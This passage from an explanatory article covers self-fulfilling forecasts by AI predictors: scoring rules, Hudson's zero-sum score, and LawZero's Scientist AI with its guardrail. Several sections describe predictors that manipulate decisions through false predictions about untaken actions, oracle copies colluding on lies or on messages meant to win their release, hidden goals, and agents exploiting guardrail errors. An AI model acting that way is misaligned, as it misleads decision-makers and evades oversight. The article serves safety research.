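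Hiding an answer also doesn't help if people can get a similar one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second's answer. A commenter on Dai's post raises the same problem for oracles that belong to different people. Suppose two newspapers have counterfactual oracles but hide their forecasts at different times. When the first hides its forecast, depositors still read the second's, so the first oracle learns how depositors react to the second's forecast, and vice versa. If depositors react to either newspaper as they did to the original one, this recreates the monthly retraining. The forecasts would drift from 40% to 10%, or to 90% if 65% of banks would have had runs without a forecast. The newspapers could avoid this by using the same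 random draw to hide both forecasts together.

Finally, the oracle must consider only its reward for the current question. If it also considered later rewards, it might forecast 100% this month because failed banks are easy to predict next month. Population-based training sometimes favoured such behaviour in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Another commenter on Dai's post describes a method that could favour this behaviour with a single model, by keeping the model after each success and randomising its parameters after each failure.

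### Forecasts for each option

A conditional prediction is a forecast of what would happen if someone took a given action. It can help even when no ordinary forecast would be correct, as with the bank whose deposits the government guaranteed if the forecast chance of a run reached 50%. A forecaster could instead publish the chance of a run with the guarantee (10%) and without it (70%), and both figures would be correct whatever the government did.

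This works because the forecast affects the bank only through the government's decision. A newspaper read by thousands of depositors is a harder case, because no single reader decides how they all react.

Hudson explains that conditional predictions also create a new way to influence events. Once the action is fixed, the prediction can't change its outcome, but the predictor can still affect which action people choose. People can't check predictions about the actions they didn't take, so a predictor can give false predictions about those actions without lowering its score.

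The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm gave a simple example in 2010. Suppose a firm can choose project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 25% chance. The firm always chooses the project with the higher predicted chance. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Project chosen | Expected score |
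|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | A | ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | B | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |

The predictor does better by making A look bad, because the firm then chooses B, which usually fails and so is easier to predict. Since the firm never tries A, nobody discovers that the prediction about A was false.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so an accurate forecast of a 25% chance of success earns as much as an accurate forecast of 75%. Developers like such rules because they don't have to specify which outcomes are good, but the rules therefore reward a predictable failure as much as a predictable success.

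Hudson gives a medical example with higher stakes. A type of patient has a 90% chance of dying in intensive care with normal care, or 20% with extra care. If the hospital has a single prediction of the patient's chance of dying, it gives extra care when that prediction is above 70%. If it has a prediction for each option, it gives extra care when that option looks better. The table also shows the expected quadratic scores.

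| Prediction | Extra care? | Patients who die | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.74 |
| 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Yes | 20% | 0.68 |
| 90% without extra care, 95% with it | No | 90% | 0.82 |

If the oracle gives a single prediction, 70% scores best, because a higher figure would bring extra care and make death unlikely. Asking for two predictions makes an honest answer possible, but a false claim that extra care is dangerous still scores better than an honest one.

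### Choosing at random

The first way around the impossibility result is to give up always choosing the best-looking action. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, have the decision-maker choose at random, with known probabilities, and divide the predictor's score by the probability of the action taken. If the firm chooses A with probability d and B with probability 1 − d, the expected score is

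d × (score for A)/d + (1 − d) × (score for B)/(1 − d) = score for A + score for B

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor can't gain by changing them. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest predictions now have an expected total of −1.255, and the lie about A lowers it to −1.479. The firm could still choose the better-looking project 99% of the time.

The drawback is that the decision-maker must leave some chance of taking each available action, however bad. Chen and colleagues proved that experts cannot otherwise have a strict incentive to be honest. If the hospital withheld extra care from 1% of patients at random, about seven more people would die for every 1,000 patients of this type. A smaller probability would reduce that harm but increase the multiplier on scores for rare choices, from 100 at 1% to 1,000 at 0.1%. The most the decision-maker might have to pay experts therefore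 grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Chen and colleagues also doubt that people would keep their promise to choose at random. In their example, a manager runs a prediction market on whether each of two software developers would finish a project on time. The market pays experts only for improving its forecast about the developer the manager hires. It gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, but an expert believes that A's true chance is 70%. If the manager always hires the developer with the higher forecast, the expert earns nothing by correcting only A's figure, but can profit by also pushing B's below 70% so that the manager hires A. Random hiring would remove this incentive, but managers want the better developer, so experts may not believe that the manager will choose at random.

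*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts' forecasts against observable proxies for each action's consequences. The decision-maker can then always take the action that looks best, but needs to find proxies that show how every option would have turned out.

### Paying for good results

Another way is to reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving an expert shares in a company. The expert profits most by recommending the best action, because the shares are worth more if the action works out well.

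The expert can reveal how good the action is by choosing how many shares to buy at rising prices. In one simple version, an expert who reports an expected value of m buys m shares, paying a price that starts at zero and rises to m for the last one. The expert's score is

m × y − m²/2

where y is the value of the actual result. If the true expected value is μ (and positive), the best report is m = μ, which earns μ²/2 on average. Suppose the hospital counts survival as 1 and death as 0. Recommending extra care then earns 0.8²/2 = 0.32, while recommending against it earns only 0.1²/2 = 0.005.

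Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment rule that encourages an expert to recommend the best action can strictly reward honesty only about that action's expected value. The hospital couldn't also pay for an accurate forecast of a particular complication, because the expert might then recommend a treatment whose complications were easy to predict. If there are several experts, the rule should also prevent them from betting against the project, because an expert who did so would profit from its failure.

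In this design, the developers deliberately give the predictor a stake in the outcome. They don't have to rate every possible result in advance, because people can rate the actual result afterwards. But the predictor then gains from a high rating however it gets one. Hudson notes that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or their ability to report it. A capable predictor might recommend an action that makes people rate the result highly without making them better off.

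### Two predictors with opposing scores

Hudson keeps symmetric scoring and always lets the decision-maker take the best-looking action, but uses at least two predictors. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so all the scores add up to zero. For two predictors, the first one's score is

s(first prediction) − s(second prediction)

where s is a symmetric, strictly proper score and both predictions are about the action taken. Taking an easily predictable action raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it.

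In the main version, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable prediction anyone gives for it. The table shows what two predictors would earn in the hospital example if both correctly predicted a 90% chance of death without extra care.

| First predictor's figure for extra care | Second predictor's figure | Extra care? | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 20% (honest) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
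| 95% (false) | 20% (honest) | Yes | −1.125 | 1.125 |
| 95% (false) | 95% (false) | No | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors lie, either one can gain 1.125 by telling the truth. If both are honest, neither can gain by lying.

Hudson's theorem covers any number of actions and outcomes and any group of two or more predictors who all know the true probabilities. Honesty is then always an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can do better by changing its report while the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the truly best action, and the predictions about that action are honest.

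The proof is easiest to follow with two predictors. Either can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, and since the scores add up to zero, both must get exactly zero in equilibrium. If one exaggerates how good an action is and the decision-maker chooses it for that reason, the other could get a positive score by telling the truth about that action. This wouldn't change the choice, because only the most favourable prediction counts. If neither exaggerates but one makes the best action look worse than it is, the other could describe it honestly, which would get it chosen and again earn a positive score, so neither situation can be an equilibrium.

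Hudson also proved that any symmetric rule with these properties must have this zero-sum form, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

The theorem doesn't guarantee honest predictions about actions that the decision-maker rejects. But if one predictor gets a rejected action badly wrong, the other could make that action look attractive enough for the decision-maker to choose it, then win by being more accurate. A decision-maker who wants reliable predictions about several actions can choose among them at random. They can leave out any action they would never be willing to take, which Chen and colleagues' method doesn't allow.

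Vague options are another problem. If a diner asks for a prediction about each restaurant but not each dish, the predictor might still influence what they order. The options should therefore be detailed, which can make the list very long. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half leads to the better result, so about 10 comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

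### Testing the zero-sum score

Hudson tested the method in the simulation described earlier, where training gave a model credit for its effect on a user's choice among eight actions. The model received eight variables describing the situation and predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each action. A randomly generated neural network determined the true outcome probabilities.

Hudson tried two versions of the zero-sum score. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different predictions that competed against each other. Both versions made predictions more accurate, for the chosen action and across all eight actions. The user's benefit also kept rising after it had levelled off under ordinary scoring.

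The second version also worked best on models that had already learned to steer, reducing steering faster and further than removing the credit for influence did. The version with identical predictions performed about the same as removing the credit. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the predictions, used more than two predictors or replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score.

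These experiments show that the scoring rule can train small models as intended. They don't test whether it would restrain a capable model that searches for the best-scoring answer, or whether it would work with real decisions.

### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorem assumes that the predictors are equally well informed, and the incentive to steer can return if one is much less informed. Suppose the hospital averages two predictions, a method that Hudson shows also works when both predictors are fully informed. If one predictor has no information and always answers 50%, its quadratic accuracy score is 0.5 whatever happens. The informed predictor's reward is its own expected score minus that 0.5, so honest predictions give it 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If it instead reports that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the average is 72.5% with extra care and 70% without it. The hospital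 then withholds the care, and the predictor's reward rises to 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

Two copies of the same model would have the same knowledge, but they might also give the same false answer. The last row of the hospital table shows that if both lie, each scores zero, as if both had been honest. The scoring rule neither rewards nor penalises them for agreeing on a lie. If each copy expected the other to answer exactly as it did, it would expect a score of zero whatever it said, so the possibility of the other telling the truth would no longer give it a reason to be honest.

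Cooperation can also help. If the hospital averages the predictions of three or more predictors, one honest predictor may not be able to change the decision alone. Hudson proved that the result still holds if predictors can form groups, because the others can then work together to profit from a liar's mistake. This relies on the predictors wanting higher scores. If they shared some other aim, such as getting released, they could cooperate to achieve that instead.

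Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this danger for oracles that may give only very short answers. If five bits is the longest safe message, users might split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles, asking each for half of the 10-bit answer. Each half could be harmless on its own, but together they could form a message that persuades people to release both oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before running the second. This safeguard won't work with Hudson's method, because the hospital needs both predictions before it decides, and each predictor's score depends on the other's answer.

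## Can a predictor be trained to have no interest in the outcome?

Hudson's zero-sum score and the counterfactual oracle both assume a predictor that tries to score well, and are designed so that honest predictions score highest. The Scientist AI proposal, which Yoshua Bengio leads at the non-profit LawZero, aims to train a predictor that isn't trying to bring anything about, including its own future accuracy.

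LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how Brazil will do at the World Cup. One way to be right is to predict defeat and then play badly. A forecasting system may also be able to make its predictions come true, because people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues try to design the training so that it never gives the system an incentive to do this.

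### Separating claims from facts

People write to persuade and deceive as well as to inform, and a model that learns to continue their text can pick up their aims and errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose sorting the training data into two forms, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a record that a particular source said it at a particular time.

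"The Earth is flat" is false, but it can be true that a website said so in 2025. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, considers what would happen if flat-Earth text flooded the internet. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, while a model trained on the sorted records would mainly learn more about the people who write it.

On most subjects, though, the records contain only what people said. Training the predictor to explain why someone claimed X also trains it to estimate the probability that X is true. A single fact, such as that a drug works, can explain hospital reports, patients' letters and prescriptions, so Bengio and colleagues expect a predictor that estimates such facts to fit the data better than one that treats each claim separately. Users could then ask whether there will be a run on a bank, rather than what a financial journalist would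 say about it.

They argue for this but don't prove it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of such statements would drift during training. For example, "X is true" might come to mean that most experts would agree with X. He suggested designing tests for such drift.

### A target that ignores what anyone wants

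Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a set of starting beliefs on the data. The starting beliefs, called the prior, spread probability over many causal models of the world and favour the simpler ones. For a question y in a context x, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models of a bank start out equally likely, and that the records are four times as probable under model A as under model B. The posterior probabilities are then 80% for A and 20% for B. If A implies a 10% chance of a run and B a 60% chance, the predicted chance of a run is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anybody would welcome a run. The prediction can still be wrong, for example if the records are poor. Bengio and colleagues call a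 predictor honest if it aims to report this figure and doesn't adjust it to achieve something.

No computer could calculate the exact posterior for every question people might ask, so a neural network has to approximate it. The network's training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is zero only when all its answers match the posterior.

Developers also have to avoid giving the network a stake in the outcome on the way to that target. Under "consequence-invariant training", they may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about. In practice, this means three things:

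- The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run.
- Results from deployment never reward or penalise the predictor.
- Developers choose between saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, by how well they fit the fixed data, and never by how their published forecasts turned out.

The ban covers anticipated consequences as well as actual ones. Bengio warned that a system trained to reduce its future errors could bias its answers now so that engineers give it more computing power. Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about what its forecasts would cause, but they can't favor one predictor over another on the grounds that its forecasts would have better consequences.

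Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and differ only in how we label them, training must treat them alike. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 using only accurate forecasts, by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

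Swapping up and down gives a mirror image of this world that is just as likely. A predictor that treats the two alike and announces 75% at −5 must announce 25% at +5. Steering to 10 requires 75% at both, so a symmetric predictor can't do it. It could still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image and steering there requires 75% at −5 and 25% at +5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require only the training process to be symmetric, since a half-trained network will almost certainly violate the symmetry.

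### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

A network could still develop a harmful tendency by accident, so the proposal also surrounds the predictor with ordinary code, called the scaffold, that controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check that Bengio and colleagues call the guardrail. It uses the same predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause some harm that the designers have specified, and how likely that harm is if the system gives no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would, but also a 30% probability that saying so would cause harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction".

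They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a set amount over never answering. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by grouping all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. The dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands, which is the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million at any point in training.

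The theorem is useful only if both factors are small enough. If C_bad were a billion in the example, the limit would be 100%. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small enough, but they don't prove it.

Their case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

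But errors often have a common cause. A predictor with one mistaken idea about how people become dependent on a chatbot could approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors shared that idea, R_shell could be 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misunderstanding would generally conflict with other things the predictor has learned, which would increase its loss. This may make such predictors rarer, but we can't infer from it how rare they are. We also can't estimate what share of accurate predictors are dangerous just by generating random networks and checking them, because a random network almost never predicts well.

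The case for a small C_bad is that nothing in training would push the predictor towards harm. Bengio compares this to the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good, a player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 good moves in a row. A program can learn to find those moves if training rewards it for winning, but Scientist AI's training would not reward it for causing harm. However, a program can also learn to play Go well by copying experts, without any reward for winning. The argument therefore also depends on contextualization, which is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people it learns about.

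Finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. Anyone who doubts the argument about C_bad can rely on a simpler result that doesn't use it. If training converges on the posterior, and using the exact posterior behind the guardrail would be safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. The result doesn't guarantee safety before then, and it again assumes that using the exact posterior is safe.

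### What the argument excludes

Bengio and colleagues limit their claims to misalignment that arises within the predictor. Besides deliberate misuse and honest, uncoordinated mistakes, they exclude:

- dangers that the data don't reveal, since they measure harm by the posterior and not by what would really happen
- priors or datasets that someone has designed to cause harm, and questions designed to trick the system
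- the safety of agents built on the predictor
- several such predictors interacting, as with two newspapers that forecast the same bank runs

The bound is also less useful for self-fulfilling forecasts because it focuses on coordinated errors. A single moderately wrong number might be enough to start a bank run, so the chatbot argument offers little protection against one. Preventing such outcomes depends heavily on how the scaffold chooses what to announce.

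### Who picks the forecast?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Bengio gave the example of an AI that people trust so much that they vote for whichever candidate it says will win, so it could name either candidate and be right.

The proposal deals with this by treating an announcement as an intervention, something done to the world from outside. Instead of asking how likely a run is, the scaffold asks how likely a run would be if it announced p. This question has one answer for each p, so the predictor has no choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. The scaffold then looks for values that satisfy

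p = Q(run | announce p)

where Q is the predictor's answer. These are the fixed points of the response function, as the predictor estimates it.

When there are several, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, which may include the predictor's own estimates of harm. In the newspaper example, suppose the designers count a bank run as harm. The guardrail measures the change in the risk of a run from the 40% chance when the newspaper prints nothing, using log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)) for a probability q.

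| Forecast announced | Chance of a run | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −1.79 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.81 |
| 90% | 90% | +2.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the two higher forecasts, and a rule that prefers less harm would choose 10% anyway.

Most depositors would probably want this, but it is still a value choice, which the designers made when they listed bank runs as harm. The choice has moved from the predictor to the scaffold, where an auditor can at least read the rule and object to it. That is much harder if the preference is hidden in a network's weights.

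In the election example, the harm estimates don't favor either forecast unless the designers decide that one candidate's victory would be harmful. Other permitted criteria don't help much. One is to prefer the forecast closest to the outcome it would produce, but both forecasts would match their outcomes exactly, so tiny errors in the predictor's estimates would determine which forecast is issued and therefore who wins. An auditor could approve this rule without noticing that problem.

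When no forecast would come true, Bengio and colleagues suggest announcing the one that comes closest. For the bank whose deposits the government guarantees once the forecast reaches 50%, announcing 50% would be wrong by 40 percentage points and announcing 49% by only 21. Under this rule, the predictor would announce a figure just under 50%, leaving the bank without a guarantee and with a 70% chance of a run. The guardrail wouldn't block this forecast if the bank would also go without a guarantee when nobody published a forecast, because announcing this figure wouldn't make a run any more likely than publishing nothing. Since the most accurate forecast is harmful here, the designers would have to write a rule that accepts a larger error to avoid it.

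All of this assumes that the predictor can predict how people would respond to forecasts nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions affect results and adding the outcomes to the data, but depositors worried about their savings may not react like the participants in those experiments.

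### Reporting every probability that could result

If the predictor gave a set of probabilities, as Heitzig proposes, neither it nor the scaffold would have to pick a single forecast. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the oracle gave it, although 0.8 is precarious in the same way as the newspaper's 0.6. If the oracle gives no forecast, she succeeds with probability 0.4.

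Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if the founder adopted some part of it and acted on that part. Requiring only that the result of announcing the set fall inside it isn't enough, because the sets containing only 0.1 and only 0.9 would both pass, and somebody would still have to choose between them. The range from 0 to 1 would also always pass, but it would give her no information.

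The smallest such set can be built up from the empty set. If the system announces nothing, her chance is 0.4, so 0.4 goes in. Announcing 0.4 would lower her chance to about 0.31, so 0.31 goes in too. Announcing 0.31 would lead to 0.23, then 0.17, and so on towards 0.1. Each step adds the results of every way of reading the set so far and removes nothing. Because a larger set never leads to a smaller result, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest set that this procedure leaves unchanged. The system reports this set, which is called the procedure's least fixed point.

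If the answer must be an unbroken range, and the founder's reaction to a range always lies between her reactions to the numbers in it, the result is 0.1 to 0.4. If she reads this and settles on 0.2, she would succeed with probability 0.15, which is within the range.

Heitzig's worked example uses a more complicated reaction, in which a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chance back towards 0.4. The smallest set then contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered values above that. The variant that includes every single-number forecast that would come true gives an unbroken interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

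That interval is as hard to use as the newspaper's range of 10% to 90%, and it also affects the founder's chance of success. In Heitzig's model, telling her 0.10 to 0.90 gives her a chance of about 0.41, barely higher than with no forecast, while a forecast of 0.9 would have given her a chance of 0.9. The interval protects her from the forecast of 0.1, but a scaffold with a rule that favours successful start-ups would have helped her much more.

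Someone must still choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision". The smallest range can depend heavily on the estimate of what happens without a forecast. If that estimate were 0.79, the range would run from 0.10 to 0.79, but if it were 0.81, the range would run from 0.81 to 0.90. The system has nothing to choose in either case, but a small error in the estimate can leave either the good outcome or the bad one out of the range. Heitzig also leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to sets that nobody has announced, since only the published answer is ever tested.

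Heitzig presents the method as a complement to Scientist AI, a way for the scaffold to break ties without discretion. He also suggests that the guardrail use a range for the probability of harm. The scaffold could then release an answer if the top of the range is low, and otherwise withhold it or refer it to a person.

### Old forecasts in new data

Even if the dataset is fixed during each training run, the next predictor's data may include events that the last predictor's forecasts influenced. The newspaper's monthly retraining shows what this can lead to, even though nothing in the retraining rewards influencing events.

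Bengio and colleagues allow later results to be added to a new, larger dataset as ordinary records, which the next predictor is trained to explain. This is safer than the newspaper's method if the records include the forecasts. Suppose 90% of banks had runs after a forecast of 90%. A predictor trained on both the forecasts and the runs learns something about how readers respond to forecasts, while one trained only on the runs may conclude that the banks were weak.

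Even good records can have gaps. If the scaffold always publishes 10%, later datasets will contain many reactions to that forecast and none to 60% or 90%, so the next predictor will have less data on the alternatives the scaffold is supposed to compare. Developers can also reintroduce selection between runs, even if each run followed the rules, by keeping or abandoning designs based on how their published forecasts turned out.

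### Goals that nobody rewarded

Another objection is that a network could develop its own goals and hide them behind plausible answers. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor break hard questions into plain-language statements and estimate the probability of each, so that a misleading argument would have to be consistent at every step. They concede that a network might also hold beliefs it can't express in words, and they rely on the bound to make such coordinated deception unlikely.

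Like the universal prior, the prior here favours simple explanations, so Christiano's argument about manipulative agents inside such explanations might also apply to it. Bengio and colleagues reply that if such an explanation came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The predictor would also predict that those agents would cause harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply works well for a malicious agent acting in our world, but less well for Christiano's simulated civilisations, because their hypothesis predicts whatever they choose to output, which could be that everything is safe.

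### Honest answers that guide an agent

As with the chess program, developers can turn a predictor with no goals into an agent by asking it about each possible action and taking the best one. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, mentioned that people had criticized the plan for this. Bengio said he intends to build agents this way, with the guardrail checking each action for harm.

An agent that searches through many plans can find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A person who submits a few plans will probably never find one of these mistakes, but an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100. If the wrongly approved plans also achieve its goal best, it will tend to pick one of them. To address this, Bengio suggests having the same network propose and check actions, and training it to avoid areas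 where the guardrail is unsure. The 2026 paper's bound doesn't cover this design.

The bound also does not cover people who misuse the system. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, and argues that preventing such a power grab will take international agreements.

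According to Wiblin, critics also doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice or ready in time. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and its guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch. Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, far too little to do this at the scale of the leading companies. It plans to start by working with small models and retraining existing ones. A retrained model might be more honest, but the guarantees would not apply to it.
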